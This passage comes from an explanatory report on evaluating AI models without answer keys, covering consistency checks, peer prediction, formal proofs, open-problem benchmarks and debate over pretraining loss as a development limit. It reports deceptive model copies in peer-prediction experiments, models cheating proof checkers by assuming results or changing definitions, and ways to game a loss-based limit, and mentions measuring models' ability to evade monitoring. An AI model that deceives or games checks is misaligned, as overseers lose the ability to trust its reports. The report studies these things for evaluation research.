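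The semi-supervised method of Shanmugam and colleagues estimates accuracy by finding clusters in several classifiers' scores, using both labelled and unlabelled items. It alternates between the same two steps as Dawid and Skene's method, but keeps the labelled items fixed at their true class. It also estimates how the classifiers' scores vary together within each class, rather than assuming that the classifiers err independently. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items, its estimates on five two-class tasks were within 1.5 percentage points of the true accuracy on average.

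The method's advantage over using labels alone shrank as the number of labels grew. Its error in estimated accuracy was 5.6 times smaller with 20 labels, 3.0 times smaller with 50, and 1.6 times smaller with 100. For classifiers built from language models, the error was 2.3 times smaller, averaged over several measures of performance. A team with 200 labels should therefore expect little improvement. Shared mistakes can also go unnoticed, because 20 labeled items may include none that every classifier confidently gets wrong.

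Zhang and Martinez also added labels to their method. For judges that beat chance, labelling 10% of the answers cut the error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 percentage points to 2.7. However, they chose the labelled answers so that the share of correct ones nearly matched the share in the whole set, which means those labels alone would have given a good estimate. They note that a random sample would help less.

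The team can combine both kinds of evidence by using the panel's estimated probability that each answer is right as the judge score in PPI++. The 200 random grades would then cancel any bias from shared mistakes. The team doesn't need to drop its weaker judges first. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that using a fixed set of labels to calibrate the full panel usually worked better than keeping only the most accurate judges.

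### Ranking and choosing models

Sometimes the team only wants to know which model is better. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate a ranking from many judges' pairwise preferences, along with how much weight each judge deserves. They add a reliability γ (gamma) for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

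chance that the judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(score of A − score of B)))

If A's score is one point higher, a judge with a γ of 3.5 prefers A 97% of the time. A judge with a γ of 0.05 prefers A 51% of the time, so its votes hardly affect the ranking. Both γ values are close to real estimates from a panel of eight judges.

On early data from Chatbot Arena, ten judge models ranked 20 models. The weighted ranking had a correlation of 0.9955 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.9699 when all judges counted equally. Three swaps between neighbours in a ranking of 20 models would give a correlation of 0.9955. This is impressive without human labels, although many of those models differed greatly in quality, which makes them easier to rank than today's leading models.

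Xu and colleagues warn that γ measures how consistently a judge follows the panel's ranking, not how often it is correct. If most of the judges prefer long answers, the ranking will partly reflect length, and the judge that follows length most strictly may get the highest weight. An accurate judge that ignores length would then look unreliable.

In *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback*, Chen, Yin and Tsang (2025) choose between language models by their consistency with a much smaller model. The small model labels each text by comparing it with known examples. The language model then labels it twice, once on its own and once after seeing the small model's label. A text counts as consistent if all three labels match, and the method picks the language model with the highest ratio of consistent to inconsistent texts.

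In tests with four language models on ten datasets, the method always picked Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was the most accurate model on six of them. In the worst case, Gemini was 7.8 points less accurate than the best model. Picking Gemini every time without using the method would have given the same results. The method also needs labels for 5% of the data, which serve as the small model's examples. For 5,000 items that is 250 labels, enough to compare the models directly.

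### Peer prediction

The methods so far need answers or verdicts that either match or don't. Peer prediction, which economists developed for collecting honest reports from people, also works on long written answers. It scores an answer by how much it helps someone predict what others will answer.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a small language model as the predictor. It first estimates the probability of another model's answer from the question alone, and then again after reading the answer under test:

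score = log(probability after reading the answer) − log(probability before)

Suppose the predictor initially gives another model's answer a probability of 25%. A clear explanation that raises this to 50% scores log(0.50/0.25), or 0.69, while a misleading answer that lowers it to 10% scores −0.92. The final score averages these values over the other models and, if there are several, over the predictors.

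The predictor doesn't have to know which answer is right. If the models and the predictor all share the same beliefs about how answers are related, each model does best by reporting honestly when the others do too. No other stable combination of strategies gives a higher average reward. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version of this result for differing beliefs, provided there are many models and predictors and their beliefs vary within limits.

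Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions from 85 domains and used the answer keys only to check the results. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, larger versions of Llama 3.1, with up to 405 billion parameters, tended to score higher. In other tests, one copy of a model answered honestly and another followed instructions to deceive. Ordinary model judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times the predictor's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor can't solve the question itself, so it depends more on the answer it reads, which widens the gap between helpful and misleading answers. They found a similar pattern with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

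The results varied with the predictor, however. When both copies were of Qwen2.5-7B, a 360-million-parameter predictor scored the honest copy higher on 79% of the questions, but a 3-billion-parameter predictor did so on only 44%.

Spotting deliberate deception is also easier than spotting honest mistakes. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with the best predictor and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, while an ordinary judge of the same size reached 0.24. When scores were averaged over whole subjects, their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The scores can be used to rank models but not to estimate what share of answers is right, because they have no fixed scale.

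### When most models share the mistake

Suppose three models have learned the wrong date for an event, 1912, and a fourth correctly answers 1913. The predictor initially gives each date a 50% probability. After reading one model's answer, it gives an 80% probability that another model will answer with the same date.

A model that gives the false date, 1912, helps to predict two of the other three answers and hurts the prediction of the third. Its average score is (2 × 0.47 − 0.92) / 3, or about 0.01. The correct model hurts all three predictions and scores −0.92. It would have scored 0.47 if it had also answered 1912.

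This doesn't contradict the theorem about honesty, because the three mistaken models give the answer they learned. The theorem also assumes that the predictor accounts for how the models' answers are related. A predictor that accounted for the shared mistake would assign a higher probability to 1912 after seeing 1913, and would penalise the correct model less.

Qiu and colleagues ran a similar test with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B. With Mistral 7B as the predictor, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored better. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, honest copies still scored better when two copies were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Honest answers also tended to score higher in a test with three honest and three deceptive models from different families, so the method does more than reward the majority.

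Peer prediction can also serve as a training reward. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to deceive, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, which restored most of the accuracy it had lost. Three of the four models that supplied those answers were honest. If most of them had shared a false belief, the same reward could have trained the model to repeat it.

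## Tests that need no answer key

Testers can find mistakes without knowing the right answer by checking whether a model's answers follow the rules of logic and probability. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and gives 0.5 to the event not happening, at least one of those figures is wrong, because the two must add up to 1. Such checks are safer than relying on agreement between models, which may share a mistake. Without an answer key, testers can also check an answer directly, by running a program or having a computer verify a proof.

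### What a contradiction proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, describe a consistency check as a pair of conditions. If some questions are related in a certain way, their true answers must be related in a matching way. A test has four steps:

1. Choose a relation that must hold. An event and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1, two wordings of a question have the same answer, and the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest can't fall from one year to the next.
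2. Generate linked questions, often with a language model, and check that the relation really holds between them.
3. Put each question to the model separately.
4. Count the violations, or measure how large they are.

The team could reword its 5,000 questions and get a second answer to each. This test compares answers across two wordings, whereas semantic entropy compares answers to a single wording. If the two answers contradict each other on 600 questions, at least 600 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, so accuracy over both wordings is at most 94%.

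If the true accuracy is 80% for both wordings, 2,000 answers are wrong. If each of the 600 contradictory pairs contains one wrong answer, the other 1,400 wrong answers form 700 pairs in which the model is wrong both times without contradicting itself. The test misses these pairs, so it gives an upper limit on accuracy but no lower limit. It is more useful for finding failures, because at least half of the answers in the contradictory pairs are wrong, compared with 20% overall.

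### Adding "not" to a sentence

Jain, Saifullah and colleagues (2023), in *Bring Your Own Data! Self-Supervised Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ran an early test of this kind on ordinary text. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and added "not" after the first "is", "was" or "were", so that April, for example, was not the fourth month of the year. A model that knows the fact should find the altered sentence less probable. Their score is the average of

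log(perplexity of the altered sentence) − log(perplexity of the original)

where a higher perplexity means that the model finds the text less probable.

The score closely tracked accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, especially for models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Some models react to "not" in any sentence, so Jain and colleagues measured the reaction on text from books, where the word should make little difference, and subtracted it. This improved the match with TriviaQA.

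In two exceptions, the score didn't match the model's accuracy. Cohere's command model did well on TriviaQA but had a low score. When the researchers asked it what type of creature a sterlet is not, it answered "Fish", as it had to the original question. It seems to have learned which words go together while ignoring the structure of the question, a weakness that TriviaQA's simple questions don't reveal. OpenAI's small text-ada-001 had a high score for its low accuracy because it changed its answer at almost every negation, so a model can react strongly to "not" without knowing the facts. The score also depends on the text being mostly true, so it would mean little on fan fiction.

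### Chess, forecasts and bail

Chess engines play so much better than people that we can see which engine won but often can't tell whether a particular move was right. Fluri and colleagues tested the engine Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect either side's chances, so the rating should stay the same. In about 180 of 200,000 such positions (0.09%), it changed by more than 0.5. In another test, on a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after Black made that move, it put the chance at 0%.

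The engine made fewer of these errors when it searched more positions, but searching eight times as many reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search algorithm that repeatedly modified the positions with the largest contradictions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. A low violation rate on random questions may therefore mean only that testers haven't searched hard enough for failures.

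Language models were much less consistent when they made forecasts. The table shows how often the violation was above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows results for GPT-4 when prompted to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, negation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
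| Ordering over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Bayes' rule links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. The row for Bayes' rule looks worse than the others partly because Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the gap for this check. A gap of 0.04 was therefore enough to count as a violation, compared with 0.2 for negation.

The negation prompt nearly eliminated large violations of the negation rule but did not help with the others. The increases in the other two rows are only five cases each and could be due to chance. Randomness in the models' answers explains few of the violations in the paraphrase test, because Fluri and colleagues found less than a fifth as many large gaps when they repeated identical questions.

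They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Even people who disagree about who deserves bail can agree that this is a mistake.

### Pricing a contradiction

Counting violations treats a small contradiction just above the threshold like a huge one. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead put a price on each contradiction. They treat the model's probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculate the profit that a trader could make for certain, whatever happens. If the model gives probability p to an event and q to its negation,

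guaranteed profit = −2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

in a market with a standard subsidy of $1. For 0.6 and 0.5 the profit is about 1 cent. For 0.89 and 0.01, which also miss a total of 1 by ten points, it is almost 6 cents, because ten points matter more when a probability is close to zero. The same method prices violations of nine other rules, so testers can add them all up.

Researchers can measure a forecast's consistency immediately but must wait for the event to measure its accuracy. To see whether consistency predicts accuracy, Paleka and colleagues used questions whose outcomes were known but came after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The table gives correlations across forecasters between this error and the average guaranteed profit.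 A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Measure | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The rule about conditional probabilities did well on both sets of questions, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The ten rules combined were only slightly better than MMLU, which doesn't test forecasting. Better models tend to be better at many things, so part of the correlation reflects general ability. Paleka and colleagues also tested only a few forecasters, the newest of which used o1-preview and o1-mini, from 2024, so the correlation may be different for the models of 2026.

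Even o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, was often inconsistent. On 58% of the prediction-market questions, its contradictions were at least as severe as giving an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5. Paleka and colleagues have also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so testers can compare forecasters years before the outcomes are known.

### Consistent but wrong

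A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation check but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may be one reason the conditional check is a better guide to accuracy. But a forecaster that treated every event as the toss of a separate fair coin would pass all ten checks without knowing anything about the world.

Training or adjusting a model to pass the checks makes them less informative. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini a question and its negation, then adjusts the two answers so that they add up to 1. Answers of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, become 0.55 and 0.45. This made the forecasts more consistent under that rule, but did not reliably make them more consistent under other rules or more accurate. A developer who trains on some checks should therefore keep others for testing, though even those would only show whether the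 model has become more consistent, not whether it has become more accurate.

### Programs that pass their tests

Checking an answer directly avoids this problem, because a model can't pass just by repeating its mistake. For programming tasks, testers write unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the results. Running a test is much easier than writing the program, so a good set of tests can be more accurate than the model and avoid the factor-two limit on judges.

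The tests can be too weak to catch a wrong program. Suppose the task is to find the median of a list, and the tests use three lists, each with an odd number of entries. A program that sorts the list and returns the middle entry passes, but it is wrong for lists of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle entries. A program that stores the three expected results would pass too.

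Some tests don't need expected results. To test a sorting program, a tester can generate a million random lists and check that each output is in order and has the same entries as the input. Those two conditions define sorting. If the tester checks only the order, a program that always returns an empty list passes.

Weak tests inflate scores, as a lenient judge does. If 60% of a model's programs are right, and the tests pass all of those and 15% of the wrong ones, the model scores 66%, and one in eleven of the programs that pass is wrong. Experts can read a random sample of the programs, and PPI++ can then correct the score. The experts should also record whether they would accept the code into a real project. A program that gives the right results can still duplicate existing code, break a feature that has no tests or be impossible to maintain.

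Simulations and later outcomes have similar gaps. A bridge design can pass in a simulator that leaves out the wind. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, but for other decisions the outcome is missing or only a proxy is available. If a judge jails a suspect, nobody can see whether that suspect would have committed a crime on bail. Arrests are an imperfect measure even for released suspects, because police don't catch everyone and sometimes arrest the wrong person.

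### Proofs of the wrong statement

A formal proof is the strictest check available. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A model could cheat by assuming the result as an axiom or changing the definition of a term in the question. To prevent this, *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) compares each proof's statement with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms and checks the proof on a separate system that the model can't reach.

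The test uses 492 unsolved conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 proved or disproved 147 of them. A second checker rejected the model's proofs for five conjectures because the formal statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that the original checker could not finish checking, which brought the total to 144. The score therefore depends slightly on the choice of checker, even with formal proofs.

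A greater risk is that the formal statement means something different from the question the mathematician asked. Google DeepMind's library of formal statements has 7,559 entries, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports 291 such errors that contributors have fixed. An audit of 100 statements, chosen mostly from problems with known solutions, found at least 14 that did not match their source:

| Effect of the error | Statements |
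|---|---|
| Meaning slightly changed, at least as hard | 7 |
| Impossible to prove as written | 4 |
| Weaker than intended | 3 |

These errors can lower a model's score by up to four points or raise it by up to three. They matter more on unsolved problems, because a weakened statement may be easy to prove even when the real problem is very hard. Suppose 30 of 1,000 statements are too weak, and a model proves all 30 along with 20 of the sound ones. Then 60% of its apparent discoveries are proofs of the wrong statement. When the library's maintainers review results from automated provers, they mostly find faulty statements, so they inspect every claimed solution to an open problem by hand.

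Errors are less common for some kinds of problem. An earlier system had resolved 44 of the conjectures in Adamczewski's test, and human reviewers found no faulty statements among them. Conjectures about whole numbers are easier to state correctly because they need few complicated definitions.

It also helps if someone else wrote the statement before the proof existed, because someone with a proof may be tempted to choose a statement that fits it. In 2026, mathematicians confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra against a statement already in the library. OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force also used the library's statement, with minor changes to its form.

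### Questions that nobody has answered

Unsolved questions have no answer key that a model could have memorised. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with about three million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Filtering these by age, views and votes left 33,916. Models then removed those that seemed vague, easy or impossible to settle, leaving 7,685, from which human reviewers chose 500.

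Models also screen the answers. In one check, a model guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question. In another, a model looks for errors of fact and logic, and in a third, a model judges whether the whole answer is correct. Each check runs three times, and an answer must pass every time before people look at it.

Nie and colleagues tested this screening on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has an answer key. The strictest version, which required approval from two models, passed 40 answers, of which 16 were right. It rejected the other 49 right answers. Its verdicts were correct 85.4% of the time, but rejecting every answer would have been correct 87% of the time, because only 65 of the 500 were right. Some of the 24 passed answers that were marked wrong may have been right, given the number of faulty keys in HLE.

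On the unsolved questions, Nie and colleagues used a version with one model, o3. These are the results by September 2025 for the models with the most answers that passed:

| Model | Answers that passed, out of 500 | Checked by people | Confirmed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 |

Across all the models, 144 questions had at least one answer that passed the screening. People had checked answers to 91 of these questions and confirmed solutions to ten. The unchecked answers may be right more often, because showing that an answer is wrong is often quicker than confirming that it is right. Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist, which the screening could not detect because it did not search the web.

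Counting the answers that pass is also a poor way to rank models. When Nie and colleagues ranked five models on the HLE questions with six different screening methods, at least four of the five came first under at least one method. Only the strongest method gave the same order as the answer key.

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also uses models as graders, on 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. Four models judge each solution, and they judged that GPT-6 Astra solved 14.0% of the problems, or about 11. If only one in nine of the accepted solutions were correct, as with the answers that people checked for *UQ*, the true number would be one or two. Graders in 2026 are probably much better than that, and Li and colleagues chose problems whose solutions are relatively easy to check. But the 14.0% is still based only on the models' verdicts, and experts would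 have to read the solutions to correct it.

Some open problems can be solved by finding an object that a computer can check. One was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. A computer can check a candidate almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026) reports that three people working with Claude found such a matrix in August.

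That problem belongs to a set of 50 for which mathematicians wrote separate checking programs. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions. It later removed another because the smallest counterexample, if there is one, might be too large for the program to check. Adamczewski reports Epoch AI's estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems can't be solved in the required form, so nobody knows what score a perfect model would get. When a program accepts a solution, Epoch AI adds it to the main count only after a mathematician confirms it (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

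*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents HorizonMath, a similar set of 113 mostly unsolved problems with automatic checks. For some problems, the check compares a proposed formula with a very precise numerical value. Adamczewski points out that a match is strong evidence but not a proof, and that HorizonMath needs a model judge to reject answers that merely copy the number.

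A correct solution can also turn out to matter less than people expected. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a problem from the mathematician Will Brian, who had tried and failed to solve it several times since 2019 and planned to publish the AI's solution. Epoch AI later decided the problem was not notable enough and removed it.

### What one verified proof shows

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt each at 68 open conjectures, with a limit of $300 per attempt. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Paul Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none.

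One of the two, number 74, is about graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some of them. A graph is bipartite if its points can be coloured with two colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Suppose any n points of a graph, with the edges between them, can be made bipartite by removing at most f(n) edges, where f grows without limit. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f grows. GPT-6 Astra proved that if f grows slowly enough, the graph never needs more than three.

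The check establishes that this theorem is true without anyone having to know the answer or trust the model. But it covers only the formal statement that some such f exists. Adamczewski and Bloom think the argument also works for a particular f, roughly log n / log log n, but the computer did not check that stronger claim.

The proof shows that GPT-6 Astra could solve this problem. It was not a lucky attempt, since the model solved the problem in all six attempts, which cost $47 to $271 each, and seems to have found three different arguments. This doesn't mean it can solve similar problems. In the main test, its other 66 attempts produced no solution that counted. If the 68 conjectures were a random sample from a larger collection, the Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 0.8% to 10%. Bloom chose them by hand, so even that interval may not apply to other open problems.

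The success rate also depends on the budget. GPT-6 Astra disproved a third conjecture, but the result didn't count because it cost $405 and the limit was $300. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it resolved five in all, but those attempts cost more than $220,000. It may also have found correct arguments that it couldn't write in Lean, because some rely on known results that nobody has yet added to Lean's library. A low score can therefore understate a model's mathematical ability.

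Announced proofs are even weaker evidence of a model's success rate, because the people who announce them rarely report how many other problems the model tried. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Later models may have trained on these proofs, so a fair comparison of those models would have to leave out the solved problems.

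A proof checker also cannot judge whether an idea is new or important. Experts still have to read the proofs for that, and Adamczewski and Bloom say this work has only begun. Their test supplies the questions, so it doesn't measure whether a model can find a question worth asking, which is the harder task in much mathematical research.

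## Using prediction loss on unlabelled text

Testers can also score a language model on unannotated text. They show it the start of a page, record the probability it gives to each possible next word, and check which word comes next. That word is the correct answer, so a million words make a million test items without any experts. But these items measure how well the model predicts text, while testers want to know how often its answers are right.

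### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If that was 50%, the word adds −ln(0.5), or 0.69, to the total. If it was 1%, the word adds 4.6. The loss is the average over all T tokens in the text:

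loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln(probability given to the token that came next)

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2.0, and a loss of 0.6 gives about 1.8. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty about each token is, on average, equal to that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Researchers often report the loss under the name log-perplexity.

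Both figures depend on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a text of 1,000 bytes (about 1,000 English letters) a total probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, so they predict it equally well. One tokeniser cuts the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200:

| | Tokens | Loss | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 0.289 |
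| Model B | 200 | 1.00 | 2.7 | 0.289 |

Model B looks worse only because it spreads the same total over fewer tokens. Bits per byte removes this effect by dividing by the length of the text, which is the same for every model:

bits per byte = (T × loss) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

The result also measures compression. A program that used either model's predictions could store these 8,000 bits in about 289 bits, not counting the model itself. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, as building a compressor on a very large body of data.

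### Loss and benchmark scores

Predicting text well can require other abilities. For example, the last line of a worked calculation is much easier to predict for a model that can do the calculation. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for training models, the team behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 preferred loss to task benchmarks for a similar reason.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks and found that average scores rose almost linearly with how well the models compressed text.

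A newer test covers reasoning models, which get much of their ability from training after pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the loss of the base model behind each of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A base model is the version after pretraining, before the developer trains it to solve problems or hold a conversation. Ivanov then predicted each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A formula using only the tokeniser-adjusted loss and the release date explained 90% of the variation in scores.

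In that formula, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher at the same loss, so an estimate based only on loss would underrate newer models. The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so the gain at a fixed loss was about half the overall gain.

The formula is also less precise for a single new model than the 90% suggests. If the 19 scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the unexplained 10% of the variance would leave prediction errors with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. A prediction for another model of the same kind would then be accurate to within about ±3 points at best, which is almost three months of progress among the best open models. The past correlation doesn't limit how large the error could be for a model trained in an unusual way.

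Loss doesn't determine accuracy on a particular question either. Suppose a model gives the right option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 40%. If the other three options get 20% each, the model picks the right one. If one of the wrong options gets 50%, the model picks that one. The loss on the right option is 0.92 in both cases. In longer text, averaging the loss over all tokens can hide a large difference on an important word. Suppose two models predict a 500-token medical summary equally well except for the correct dose, which one gives a probability of 90% and the other 10%. Their average losses differ by only 0.004.

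### OpenAI's figures

In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use this measure to compare their models. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values:

| Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
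| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, still to come |

The last row is a forecast, and loss alone gives little basis for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models, all measured on the same held-out set of OpenAI's own code. Two straight lines fit the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one.

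The break could be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model of about March 2026 in similar terms. If so, the fast decline should slow once OpenAI has caught up. gw doesn't claim to have shown that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. The two explanations predict different losses for the next few models, so new data could distinguish between them.

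The measurements also have weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser used 3% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 would be 0.877 on the old scale, and the change of tokeniser would explain part of the apparent standstill after GPT-4. OpenAI also admits its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way loss was measured, which the blog's author doubts but can't rule out.

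General measures of ability show no such break. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss can't measure this because it scores the model's prediction of each token given text that someone else wrote. A model solving a problem has to build on its own earlier steps, sometimes for thousands of tokens.

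### A limit based on loss

The debate about loss is partly about how to slow AI development. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) traces it to September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down together without settling how to measure their speed. Pachocki proposed common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea in a statement quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase. He hoped the field could agree to common limits, which he thought would help ensure safety and control.

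Loss needs no answer key and changes smoothly, and a developer can measure it before the later training that turns a base model into a capable agent. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also noted in the post that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, so a developer can't change the result by letting the model think for longer. A METR employee, speaking personally, called a limit on loss much better than a limit on computing power, because much of the recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

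Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and praised loss as a tool for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One is that loss misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for good results on tasks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. Epoch AI's public scores are close to them:

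| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores about 20 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. On OpenAI's chart, the loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153.

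Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game the measure. Normally they want a low loss, but under a limit they would want a high one, and they could raise a model's loss without making the model any weaker. For example, a developer could train a model to assign a 10% probability to a meaningless token at every step, then block that token whenever anyone uses the model. The reported loss would rise by −ln(0.9), or 0.105, which would hide about eight months of progress at the recent rate. Ivanov gives a more extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could be as capable as any other model.

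Kaplan's last objection is that the limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica points out that developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods and apply them as soon as the limit was raised.

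These objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone, but the limits Pachocki proposed would use other measurements too. A cap on loss could still slow developers without stopping them. If Ivanov's results for open models held for the leading companies, capping loss would cut the rate of progress to about half, with an interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov treats this as the most a cap could achieve and doubts that the results would transfer, because later training might speed up if it became the only way to improve.

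Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what a limit is meant to control, but most of them bring back the problem of grading difficult work. In his reply, he also makes a good argument against limits on computing power, noting that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer.

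### When a low loss misleads

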